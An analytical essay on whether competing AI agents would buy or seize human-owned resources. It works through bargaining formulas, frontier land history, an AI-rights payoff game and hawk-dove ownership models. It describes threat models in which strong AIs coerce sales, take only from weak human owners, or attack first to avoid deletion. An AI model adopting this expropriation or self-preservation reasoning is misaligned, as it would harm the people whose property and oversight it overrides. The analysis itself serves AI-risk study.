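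Behind the frontier, selection is weaker still. A colony can leave a few members behind with very little effect on its progress in the race. They can then develop the place and hold it, because invaders would lose more than they gained. Hanson concludes that fairly arbitrary choices about who stays behind would shape most of the settled region for a long time. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. The model thus supports the idea that competition can last a very long time, but gives little reason to think that agents that spared Earth would remain at a disadvantage.

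### Reasons to expect a lower cost

AI agents would give up less by leaving human-held resources alone if they could soon leave Earth. Industry in space might be able to start small. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculates that a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. Agents that expected to expand this way would have little reason to fight over farmland. Another commenter objects that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and compares the gap between today's research and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant.

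Faster growth shortens the period in which Earth matters, but an agent that shows restraint loses more in each month of that period. The total loss depends on how many doublings agents complete before they leave Earth. Sunlight there can power about 13 doublings, over which an agent that grew 1 per cent slower would end up only about 9 per cent smaller than its rival.

Human assets may also be less useful to AI agents than their size suggests. Binder points out that today's factories suit human workers, and that growth would be faster with machines designed for robots. Minerals would not run short for a long time, and mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth very little. Epoch AI finds that most robot parts are not scarce either. The main exception is precision gearing, which would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000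 a year, some 30 times present output. An agent trying to grow quickly might gain much more from a few specialised gear factories than from all the houses and farms in a country.

Power could also be a weak constraint. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs AI companies little compared with chips, so they can afford new supply. Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*. If AI's demand doubled every year for six years from 30 gigawatts, it would reach about 1.9 terawatts, roughly half the world's current average electricity supply. Binder expects supply to quadruple over about the same period once automation begins. That would cover AI's demand several times over, though robots and new factories would compete for the same power.

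The assets that matter most early on also depend on human workers. *The industrial explosion* predicts a first stage in which AI directs human labour and raises physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots can take over. An agent that took people's assets during this stage could lose the workers who run its mines and factories. Taking is therefore most valuable when AI agents most need human cooperation. Once robots can do the work, that need no longer protects people, and their assets may still be large compared with what AI agents own.

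Leads can also disappear if the follower copies the leader's technology, as Forethought thinks it might. Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the output if production doubles annually, but this holds only if the follower doesn't catch up that way. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay replies that spies and leaks work at human speed, so they won't keep up with a leader whose technology advances a hundred times faster than normal. This is a good objection where the followers are human, but rival AI agents could copy one another much faster, and an agent only a month behind would have little to copy.

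Launching first is not always an advantage. Hanson thinks that while the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions could overrun colonists who left early. In his view, those at the frontier can outrun reprisals only once growth at home slows. An agent that strips human land to reach the stars a month sooner may therefore lose its colonies to rivals that stayed behind and kept growing.

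## Seizing compared with buying

A restrained agent can still buy what humans own if the owners are willing to sell. How much it loses through restraint therefore depends partly on how much more it pays for an asset than it would have spent on seizing it. Economists have studied the same choice among people. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* assumes that groups competing for scarce resources negotiate or raid, depending on which they expect to bring the greater net benefit.

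### The highest price an agent would pay

Suppose an AI agent wants a human-owned power station that would be worth V to it. If it buys the station at price P, it gains

V − P

If it tries to seize the station, it can expect to gain

p(1 − d)V − k − s

Here p is the chance of success, d is the share of the station's value that the seizure destroys, k is the cost of using force, and s is any penalty that follows, such as a fine, a reprisal or lost trade. Buying is the better option as long as the price is below

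P* = V − p(1 − d)V + k + s

In one example, a station is worth 100 and the agent is far stronger than the owner, with p = 0.99, d = 0.1 and k = 2. With no penalty, seizing the station gains the agent 87.1, so it will buy only if the price is below 12.9. A penalty of 50 reduces the gain from seizing to 37.1, and the agent will then pay up to 62.9. A penalty above 87.1 would make seizing worse than doing nothing, and the owner could charge up to 100.

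| Situation | p | d | k | s | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and agent about equally strong | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 85 |
| Agent far stronger | 0.99 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 12.9 |
| Agent far stronger, with a penalty | 0.99 | 0.1 | 2 | 50 | 62.9 |
| Agent far stronger, but owner can wreck half the station | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 52.5 |
| Agent certain to win at no cost | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
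| Agent takes the station by changing the law | 0.99 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

As the gap in strength widens, p approaches 1 and k approaches zero, so the highest price falls towards dV + s. The owner can then charge only for the damage a sale avoids, plus the penalty the agent escapes. A skilled agent might also avoid most of the damage by hacking the station's control system or by getting a government to change the rules. The owner's bargaining power would then come almost entirely from the penalty.

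An owner who faces such a threat has good reason to accept a very low price. If she refuses and the agent attacks, she has a 1 per cent chance of keeping the station. Even if the station is worth 150 to her, so that she would never freely sell it to a buyer who values it at 100, she does better to take 10 than to fight. Both sides prefer this sale to a seizure, and the owner signs a contract, but she loses nearly as much as she would in an outright seizure. A sale under threat can therefore be very close to expropriation, and humans could be left with little even if AI agents always bought and never attacked.

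### Raids and treaties in the United States

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, used a model of this kind to explain how white settlers acquired land from American Indians. They borrowed it from the economics of lawsuits, according to a Truth on the Market blog post of the same name. Each side first decides whether to press its claim to a piece of land or drop it. If both press, they either negotiate or fight. Fighting uses up resources the two sides could have divided, just as a trial uses up money the parties could have kept by settling. Both sides should therefore usually prefer a bargain, and Anderson and McChesney wanted to know why bargains became rarer as the frontier moved west.

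In each decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties with Indian nations far outnumbered battles, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. After the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply, and treaties stopped. Still, Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* cites Anderson and McChesney's figure of some $800 million paid for Indian land by the twentieth century.

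Anderson and McChesney's main explanation is the standing army. Early settlers who wanted Indian land had to fight for it themselves or raise a militia, and they had a good chance of losing. Anderson later told the Hoover Institution that Indian fighters knew the terrain better and could shoot arrows faster than Americans could fire muskets, so the Americans nearly always negotiated for fear of heavy losses. The Mexican War of the 1840s gave the United States a standing army, and the Civil War greatly enlarged it. Settlers could then have professional soldiers fight for them at taxpayers' expense.

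In the formula, the army raised p and lowered the part of k that fell on the people who wanted the land. Suppose settlers want land worth 100. If they fight for it, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, will destroy a tenth of its value and will spend 40. Seizing the land gains them 32, so they will pay up to 68 to buy it instead. If the army bears 38 of the 40, seizing gains them 70 and they will pay only up to 30. The war wastes as much as before, but the settlers no longer bear most of the waste. Thomas Jefferson warned in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

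Soldiers also had their own reasons to fight. *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (Birzer, 2017) reports the main findings of Anderson's book, which develops this point. A permanent army created full-time officers and military bureaucrats whose careers and budgets gained from war, and better communications helped the army coordinate its attacks. Using regression analysis, a statistical method for estimating the effect of each factor, Anderson attributes almost 11 additional battles a year to the Mexican War and about 25 to the Civil War.

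These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The army grew at the same time as the settler population, and in 1862 Congress passed laws that promoted a transcontinental railway and offered settlers free farms. A jump in the number of battles after the Civil War could reflect any of these changes. The end of treaty-making in 1871 is also ambiguous evidence. Congress stopped it partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate approved, and the government went on acquiring land by statute and executive order.

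Militias were not always peaceful either. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) makes this point against the Independent Institute's essay, which relies on Anderson and McChesney. In the Sand Creek massacre of 1864, volunteers enlisted for a hundred days attacked Cheyennes camped under army protection. An army court of inquiry condemned the attack.

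An Independent Institute review of Anderson's book objects that the book gives too little weight to land that the government took without compensation. Counting treaties and battles can also understate the use of force, because a land transfer that was later enforced by the army still counts as a treaty. In 1835, for example, a small group of Cherokees signed away the nation's land in Georgia in a treaty that the Cherokee Nation rejected as invalid, and the army later marched the Cherokees to Oklahoma.

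### The price of land under threat

If force affects the terms of a sale as well as the choice between sale and war, Indian nations should have received less for their land as the United States grew stronger. Wood tested this on treaties with the United States in *The elasticity of force* (1992), a thesis that Anderson supervised, and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid. In *Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), Spirling used the wording of almost 600 treaties to rank them by how harsh their terms were, and found that the terms became harsher over the nineteenth century.

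In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres to the government for $1,410,000, according to the Independent Institute's essay. That is about 6 cents an acre, while the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. Not all of the difference was profit, because surveying and selling land cost money. The government then failed to pay what it had promised. By 1862 thousands of settlers were arriving, and after a crop failure the hungry Santee tried to retake the land by force. They were defeated within about a month.

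The Santee case suggests that humans who sell to a much stronger agent should be wary of payment in instalments. Once the agent has the land, the sellers have even less to bargain with, and there may be nobody who can make the agent keep paying. Immediate payment would be safer, but the agent could seize that too.

### Whether rights for AIs would make trade safer

The discussion so far has treated the human owner as a passive target, but humans can also attack AIs by switching them off or retraining them. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes conflict likely, because AI companies own their systems and can legally delete any whose goals differ from the company's. A capable AI with different goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does.

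Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

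A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. It would transfer value from humans to AIs, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it later, and AIs would expect this. It also works only for some payoffs. AIs that comply while humans exploit them must get more than the 1,000 they would get from fighting back, and humans must get more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AIs alone. If a successful attack is worth 5,000, humans can hand over 1,500 and satisfy both conditions. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer works, because humans would have to hand over more than 1,000 to satisfy the AIs but less than 999 to come out ahead themselves.

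Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, but no court could enforce a general promise not to attack, because a successful attacker would destroy the court. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack. In the formula for seizing, the future trade an AI would lose by attacking becomes part of the penalty s.

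This seems a good reason to let AIs trade, but the model makes peace look easier than it is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more bargains. That is true only at very low discount rates. If an agent values each bargain at least 0.06 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of bargains is worth no more than 5,000. With one bargain a day, that is a discount rate of about 25 per cent a year. An agent that could double its capital every year would value the whole series at only about 1,600, since it could seize 5,000 at once, reinvest it and soon have far more than trade would bring. Trade could still be worth more than seizing if the bargains grew in value along with the economy.

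Mutual attack is still possible with trade, because an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, staying peaceful is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Rights for AIs would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, which is an improvement but doesn't guarantee peace.

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. A far stronger AI might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. They add that trade in resources alone protects humans only until those resources reach whoever values them most. After that, humans would have to sell their labour. Salib and Goldstein think AIs could still find it worthwhile to hire humans long after AIs are better at every task, because an AI that spends time on a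 low-value job can't spend it on a more valuable one. But a human worker also needs land and energy, and an AI that can use them to build more machines may value the land more than the worker's labour.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but both concern groups of people who could still hurt or help each other, which is unlike trade with a partner that doesn't need the other side.

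### Whether humans should want a settlement

Matthew Barnett of the AI start-up Mechanize is more optimistic about very capable AIs. He argues that they could become far richer than humans by selling their work lawfully, so they would have little reason to accept the losses and risks of violence, just as Jeff Bezos does not need to rob a minimum-wage worker. Weaker humans would be easier to defeat, but they would also be less of a threat and less worth defeating. Barnett still puts the chance that AI with different goals directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent if transformative AI arrives this century.

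Barnett's argument draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war when a bargain would spare both sides the losses. Fearon answered that they may misjudge each other's strength, distrust each other's promises or want something they cannot divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and advanced AI.

One critic accepts that humans and AIs would probably negotiate, but denies that humans would like the result. An AI has no reason to concede more than it would lose in a war, and a much stronger AI may lose very little. Barnett has suggested that humans could live well on a tiny share of total resources, such as 0.01 per cent. That share of the reachable universe would be immense wealth, but 0.01 per cent of Earth's land is about the area of Connecticut. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion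 people would need about 4 per cent of the land. The AI would therefore have to concede far more than 0.01 per cent during the early period, when land and energy on Earth matter most to its growth.

Another critic argues that as humans lose the ability to resist, the bargain they can get becomes worse, until AIs offer them only a painless death in exchange for everything they own. This would still be a bargain in Fearon's sense, because both sides would prefer it to a painful war.

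The gap in strength also makes promises hard to trust. An owner who can defend a power station fairly well might agree to lease it for payments totaling 85 (the first row of the table of prices). A few years later, the agent may be so strong that it would pay only 12.9, which gives it a strong reason to demand new terms. Fearon's second cause of war is therefore a serious problem even if neither side misjudges the other and everything they want can be divided.

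Barnett's best argument is that an AI that helps to rob humans weakens the rules that protect its own property from other AIs. Societies do not seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they might be next. AIs also become obsolete as newer models appear, so they might see humans as the first generation to need this protection.

But a state can protect some owners' property and not others'. Murtazashvili calls this a "selective enforcement regime" in *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands*. The loss of Indian property did not make settlers' farms less secure. By the end of the nineteenth century, millions of settlers held secure title to land, while the government had forced Indian nations onto reservations and controlled what they could do there.

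The two examples may differ because most people expect to grow old, while white settlers did not expect to become Indians. AIs would have a selfish reason to protect humans only if they thought that newer AIs would otherwise treat them the same way. That is possible if old AIs end up weak and living on their savings, but much less likely if an AI can upgrade itself or if the rules clearly distinguish machines from humans.

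### When a rival does not pay

Suppose a restrained agent and a taker each acquire a power station worth 100, and the owners ask for 60. The restrained agent gains 40. The taker, with the same strength as before and no penalty, gains 87.1, so the restrained agent falls 47.1 units behind with each station. The restrained agent may also run out of money first. With 60 units to spend, it can buy one station, while a taker that spends 2 on each seizure can attempt thirty, if there are that many to seize.

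Paying human owners a fair price makes this handicap larger. If many restrained agents bid for the station, they might push the price to 95, which is very good for the owner but leaves the winning bidder with a gain of only 5. The owner could then spend or invest the 95, but a taker might seize that too.

The handicap is still proportional to how much humans own relative to the agent. Paying full price would seriously set back an agent no richer than the humans it buys from, but would barely affect one that is far richer than they are.

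Competition also weakens the protection that trade provides. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, which would lose all its trade with humans if it attacked. Suppose instead that ten AI agents share that trade equally. Each gains 0.3 from a bargain worth 3 to the group, so an agent that could take the full 5,000 would need nearly 16,700 rounds of trade to gain as much. The other nine would lose their trade too, but the attacker would not bear that loss. An agent that kept trading would also risk a rival attacking first and ending the trade anyway.

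With a penalty of 50 for seizing, the restrained agent would gain more than the taker instead of less. The taker would gain 37.1 from its power station, and the restrained agent would gain 40 from buying one for 60. Humans too weak to impose such a penalty would need other strong agents to impose it.

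## Respect for ownership as a stable strategy

Many animals keep what they hold even though no one enforces their ownership. For example, a male butterfly that finds another male in a sunny patch of woodland often flies away after a few seconds. Giving way may leave the intruder better off, on average, than fighting would, so biologists can explain the behavior without assuming that the intruder is kind or fears punishment by others.

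### Hawks, doves and owners

An *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) is a strategy that, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can beat. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why fights between animals of the same species seldom cause serious injury. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an individual that plays strategy I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

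E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

Under the first condition, a rare newcomer does worse than residents do against residents, which are nearly all the opponents it meets. Under the second, newcomers do as well as residents against residents, but they still cannot spread because they do worse against each other than residents do against them. In biology the payoffs are changes in the expected number of offspring. For AI agents they would be gains in resources, if agents with more resources multiply or others copy them. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) warn in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that a strategy can pass this test only against a stated list of alternatives.

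In the hawk-dove game, two equally strong individuals contest a resource worth V, and each plays hawk or dove. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and losing a fight reduces its payoff by C. A dove makes a show of force but retreats if its opponent attacks. Each payoff goes to the individual named on the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

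If V is greater than C, hawks take over. If V is less than C, the population settles with a fraction V/C of hawks. With V = 4 and C = 10, that means 40 per cent hawks, and everyone earns 1.2 per contest on average. A population of only doves would earn 2, but hawks would invade it.

Maynard Smith and Parker added the difference between an owner and an intruder. Under the *bourgeois strategy*, an individual fights for what it already holds and gives way when another holds it. Suppose that everyone is the owner in half of its contests. Two bourgeois individuals never fight, because one of them is always the intruder and leaves. Each gets V half the time and nothing the other half, which averages V/2. A hawk that invades this population keeps V whenever it is the owner. Whenever it intrudes, the owner fights back, and the hawk averages (V − C)/2. Its overall average is

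½ · V + ½ · (V − C)/2 = (3V − C)/4

| Strategy of a newcomer among bourgeois residents | Average payoff | V = 4, C = 10 | V = 10, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V/2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hawk | (3V − C)/4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Dove | V/4 | 1 | 2.5 |

When the resource is worth 4 and the loser of a fight loses 10, a hawk earns only a quarter of what the residents earn, so respect for ownership is stable. When the resource is worth 10 and the loser loses 4, the hawk earns 6.5 against the residents' 5, and hawks spread. Once everyone is a hawk, they each earn 3, less than the 5 they earned when they respected each other's property. In general, respect can last among selfish individuals as long as the loser of a fight loses more (C) than the resource is worth (V), because only then is the residents' V/2 greater than the hawk's (3V − C)/4.

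According to Leimar and McNamara, animals are likely to fight dangerously when winning now is worth a great deal compared with anything they could gain later. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. An AI agent in a race that only one competitor can win would be in much the same position, because it would have little to gain later if it backed down.

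Respect for ownership can be stable even when individuals are owners in fewer than half of their contests. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) models scarce land, where most individuals own nothing at any given moment. If ten individuals compete for each plot and all have the same chance of holding one, each is the owner in only about one contest in eleven. Respect is still an ESS whenever V is less than C, unless nobody has any chance of becoming an owner.

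### Whether owners will really fight

The bourgeois strategy deters intruders only if owners fight back. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models an encounter in which the taker moves first and the owner then decides whether to fight or yield. By that point, the owner would lose more by fighting than it could expect to recover. In a single meeting it does better to yield, so the taker can ignore its threat to fight.

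Reputation can make an owner's threat to fight believable. Suppose a taker can accept a small loss to find out whether an owner fought or yielded the last time someone took from it. Owners that fought then suffer fewer attacks, so fighting can benefit them in the long run, and populations in the model often end up with full respect for property. This respect collapses if takers can learn exactly how often each owner fights. Owners then drift towards the lowest frequency that still deters an attack, which makes them all look alike. Checking them is no longer worth the loss, so takers stop checking and owners lose their reason to fight.

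Human owners would find it hard to build such a reputation against AI agents, because an owner who loses everything in the first attack has nothing left to defend in a second. People could perhaps rely on a shared reputation if AI agents expected every human to respond as the last one did, but then each person would have a reason to leave the fighting and its losses to others.

### The mirror image

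In the simple model, "owner" and "intruder" are only labels that determine which of two individuals gives way, so the opposite rule works just as well. Under that strategy, which biologists call anti-bourgeois or paradoxical, owners always yield and intruders are always willing to fight. Two individuals that follow it never fight each other, and each averages V/2. An invading hawk wins V whenever it intrudes but has to fight whenever it is the owner, so it again averages (3V − C)/4. The strategy is therefore stable under the same condition, V less than C.

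AI agents could thus avoid fighting one another under a convention that every owner gives up its property on demand. Such a convention is very rare in nature. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species in which observers had reported residents systematically retreating from intruders: a social spider and a captive fish, the goldeye.

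Maynard Smith suggested that the mirror image, in which owners always give way, could not be stable when contests are repeated, because individuals would keep losing their territories and never have time to breed. Kokko and colleagues tested this in a model where individuals breed only until another displaces them, and found that the mirror image could be stable but seldom evolved. They simulated 1,000 populations in which everyone always fought at first, with death rates, risks of fighting and rates of encounter chosen at random. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 populations, and 398 never stopped fighting. The mirror image evolved in only 10, where owners died from causes other than fighting at, on average, 44 times the rate of individuals without a territory.

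Respect for ownership usually won because frequent fighting kills many intruders, which leaves the survivors with less competition for territories that fall vacant. Waiting then becomes better than attacking. Owners have no similar reason to give way, since a territory is worth more when it has fewer challengers. This is a good explanation for birds and insects, but it would not carry over easily to AI agents, which may not die in fights. Human property also rarely falls vacant, because it passes to heirs.

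Mistakes about who owns what also favour the bourgeois strategy. For instance, an intruder may take itself for the owner while the real owner is away. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that such confusion makes respect for ownership stable under a wider range of conditions. But they concluded that it does not fully explain why the opposite strategy, in which owners give way to intruders, is so rare.

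A third reason is that owners are often better fighters or have more to lose. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a convention favouring the side with less to gain can be stable once everyone follows it, but cannot spread in a population that has ignored the difference in what each side stands to gain. Owners also tend to be strong, because strong individuals win territories and keep them. In one of Kokko and colleagues' simulations, 94 per cent of owners were strong fighters, compared with 48 per cent of those without a territory. Intruders challenged owners in about 23 per cent of encounters in that simulation, compared with 40 per cent when all individuals were equally strong.

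The mirror-image convention, in which owners yield to intruders, does much better when individuals choose whom to approach. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated agents that learned from their own payoffs how to behave as hosts, how to behave as visitors and whom to visit. When agents visited each other at random, the two conventions evolved equally often. When they could learn whom to visit, the mirror image usually evolved, because hosts that happened to yield attracted more visitors, and those visitors learned that aggression brought higher payoffs. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) concludes that ownership norms rarely evolve as pure conventions when stakes are low, and that when stakes are high they predominate but are no longer pure conventions.

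These simulations seem closer to AI agents' situation than random meetings do, because a taker would pick its targets. A human owner who yielded once might attract more takers. People, however, appear to favor the owner. In a laboratory version of the hawk-dove game, *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) found that possession led players to coordinate only on the rule that the owner wins, and that this effect was strongest when the owner had earned the asset. But the players had presumably lived with property all their lives, so the experiment can't show which convention would arise among agents that had not.

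### What the butterflies showed

Early experiments seemed to show that animals settle disputes by ownership alone. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and intruders usually leave with little fight. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the biologist Larry Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness on the other days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long, damaging fight, as if each took itself for the owner. According to Yee, Gilbert never published the study because a virus killed his butterflies before he could finish it.

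In another experiment, Hans Kummer let a male hamadryas baboon spend 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male then avoided conflict and left her to the first. When Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, the male who had been with her first again kept her. A difference in strength can't easily explain both results.

The most famous case is the speckled wood butterfly. In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies watched males defend patches of sunlight on the floor of Wytham Woods, near Oxford. He caught the owner of a patch, waited for another male to settle there and then released the original owner. The newcomer won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a few minutes and the original owner had held it for hours. Captivity might have weakened the original owners, so Davies also released some onto empty patches, which they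 quickly reoccupied. Theorists took the result as proof that a convention alone can settle a contest.

Later work did not confirm it. Leimar and McNamara cite field observations in which owners that had left their patch for a while usually won it back after a contest in the air. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented with two populations of the species and concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue. They also ruled out the idea that residents win because the sun has warmed them. Instead, more aggressive males seem to accumulate as residents, and each win makes another more likely. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* likewise found that more active males tend to win, while age and body shape make little difference.

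Davies now agrees that he accepted the idea of an arbitrary convention too quickly. He told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that sunny patches were so plentiful that most males got one eventually, so none was worth a serious fight. The patches do have some value. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that residents mated about twice as often as other males in an enclosure with a single patch. But an intruder that can soon find a patch elsewhere gains little by fighting for an occupied one, and contests escalate when patches are scarce.

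In their 2023 review, Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win, most likely because they fight better or value the resource more. Kokko and colleagues had argued earlier that conventions might matter more than the evidence suggests, because researchers often count only actual fights. One study of cichlid fish, for example, left out the 95 per cent of cases in which the intruder simply retreated. The criticism is fair, but those intruders may have retreated because they expected to lose, not because they were obeying a convention. The animal evidence therefore gives good reason to expect respect for owners that can defend themselves, but much less reason to expect it for owners that can't.

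### Which assumptions fail for humans

Ownership is at least partly clear between humans and AI agents, because registers record who owns most land and companies, but it becomes less clear when AI agents run the property. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of great tits from their territories, let replacements settle and then released the original owners. The two pairs fought longer and more physically than neighbours do, and the longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. If other agents went by possession and not by legal title, they might likewise treat an AI agent that had managed a factory for absent shareholders for ten years as its holder.

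The assumption that roles alternate fails once AI agents are much stronger than humans. At first, humans can still take from AI agents by switching them off or seizing their computers. Later, humans would nearly always be the owners and AI agents the intruders. This alone would not end respect for ownership, because with V = 4 and C = 10, an AI agent that attacked an equally strong human owner would lose 3 on average, while one that gave way would lose nothing. But an agent that never needs humans to respect its own property gains nothing from a convention that includes them. It could respect other AI agents' property and take from humans, a strategy that the model does not include. If humans could not punish agents for doing this, the strategy would invade a population of agents that respected everyone's property.

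The assumption of equal strength also fails, with more serious consequences. The cost C deters only an intruder that might lose, so an AI agent almost certain to win can ignore it even if C is far greater than V. The biologist Alan Grafen raised a separate objection, that intruders with no other prospects may fight whatever the risk.

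## Owners too weak to defend themselves

Respect for ownership lasts among equals because an intruder that attacks has an even chance of losing. Suppose instead that the intruder wins with probability p and the owner always fights back. If the resource is worth V and the loser of a fight loses C, an attack gains the intruder on average

pV − (1 − p)C

and leaving gains it nothing. Attacking is therefore the better choice whenever

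p > C/(V + C)

With V = 4 and C = 10, as in the earlier example, an intruder gains on average from attacking if its chance of winning is above about 0.71. An intruder that wins 99 per cent of its fights gains an average of 3.86 per attack, so an outside penalty would have to exceed that amount, which is almost the full value of the resource, to deter it. Without a penalty, the intruder's loss from a defeat would have to be more than 99 times the value of the resource.

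A weak owner that resists loses 9.86 on average, so it does better to leave at once. The intruder then gets the full 4 without a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that attacking when stronger and retreating when weaker is a stable strategy whenever C/V is greater than (1 − p)/p, where C is the cost of losing a fight, V is the value of the resource and p is the stronger side's chance of winning. At p = 0.99, losing a fight only has to cost more than about 1 per cent of the resource's value. AI agents could therefore take whatever they wanted from humans with little visible fighting.

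### How much stronger an attacker must be

Biologists call an animal's ability to win a fight over a resource its *resource-holding potential*. Allen and Krofel (2018) define it in *Resource Holding Potential* as the physical traits that affect this ability. Maynard Smith and Parker also include circumstances that favour one side, such as a better position. An AI agent's resource-holding potential might depend on its machines, its hacking skill and its speed.

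Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2020), in *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game*, suggest a simple way to turn strength into a chance of winning. If the intruder has strength R₁ and the owner has strength R₂, the intruder wins with probability R₁/(R₁ + R₂). The condition for attacking then becomes

R₁/R₂ > C/V

In the example, an attack is worthwhile once the intruder is 2.5 times as strong as the owner. An AI agent that started out equal to a human owner and doubled its strength every year would reach that point in about 16 months. If the harm from losing a fight were 100 times the value of the resource, attacking would still become worthwhile in less than seven years. More dangerous fights would therefore delay attacks by an agent that keeps getting stronger, but would not prevent them.

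Meeting the same opponent repeatedly does little to protect a weak contestant, because its attempts at punishment mostly hurt itself. Hall and colleagues simulated pairs of animals contesting a series of resources that neither owned. The animals shared stably only if fights did little harm and the two were about equally strong. In most other cases, one animal dominated and the other gave way. When the animals did not know each other's strength, those using the most successful strategies fought for a limited period to find out, then settled into a relationship without fights.

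### Respect for strong owners only

An AI agent that respects other AI agents' property but takes from humans could be following a rule based on strength. It would defend what it holds and take only from owners it would probably beat.

Suppose nine in ten of an agent's contests are with equally strong AI agents, and in the tenth it finds a resource that a human owns. An agent that respects every owner averages 2 in contests with its equals and gets nothing from the human, for an overall average of 1.8 per contest. A selective agent does as well against its equals and gains 3.86 from the human, so it averages about 2.19, or 21 per cent more. If only one contest in a thousand involved a human, the selective agent's advantage would be about 0.2 per cent.

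Selective agents could therefore spread from a single newcomer, no matter how rarely AI agents and humans met, unless something made the agents lose more than they gained by taking from humans. Their advantage would shrink as humans ran out of things to take, but by then respecting all owners would no longer help the humans.

Competition among a few large agents may make peace even harder. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, studied small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. They found that evolution makes players reject more peaceful divisions than they would in an ordinary equilibrium, where each seeks the highest payoff for itself. In a small group, a player can get ahead by accepting a loss if its rival loses more. This is mainly a danger to AI agents that compete with each other, but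 it would also affect humans if an agent wanted their resources in order to gain on a rival.

### Mistakes about who is weak

An agent that takes only from weak owners has to know which owners are weak. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a population of large and small animals in which large animals always beat small ones. Each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size. A third of these judgements are wrong, but no animal mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one. The rule "attack if the opponent looks smaller, retreat if it looks larger" was stable as long as the harm from losing a fight was between about a fifth of the resource's value and 18 times its value, so such mistakes give weak owners little protection.

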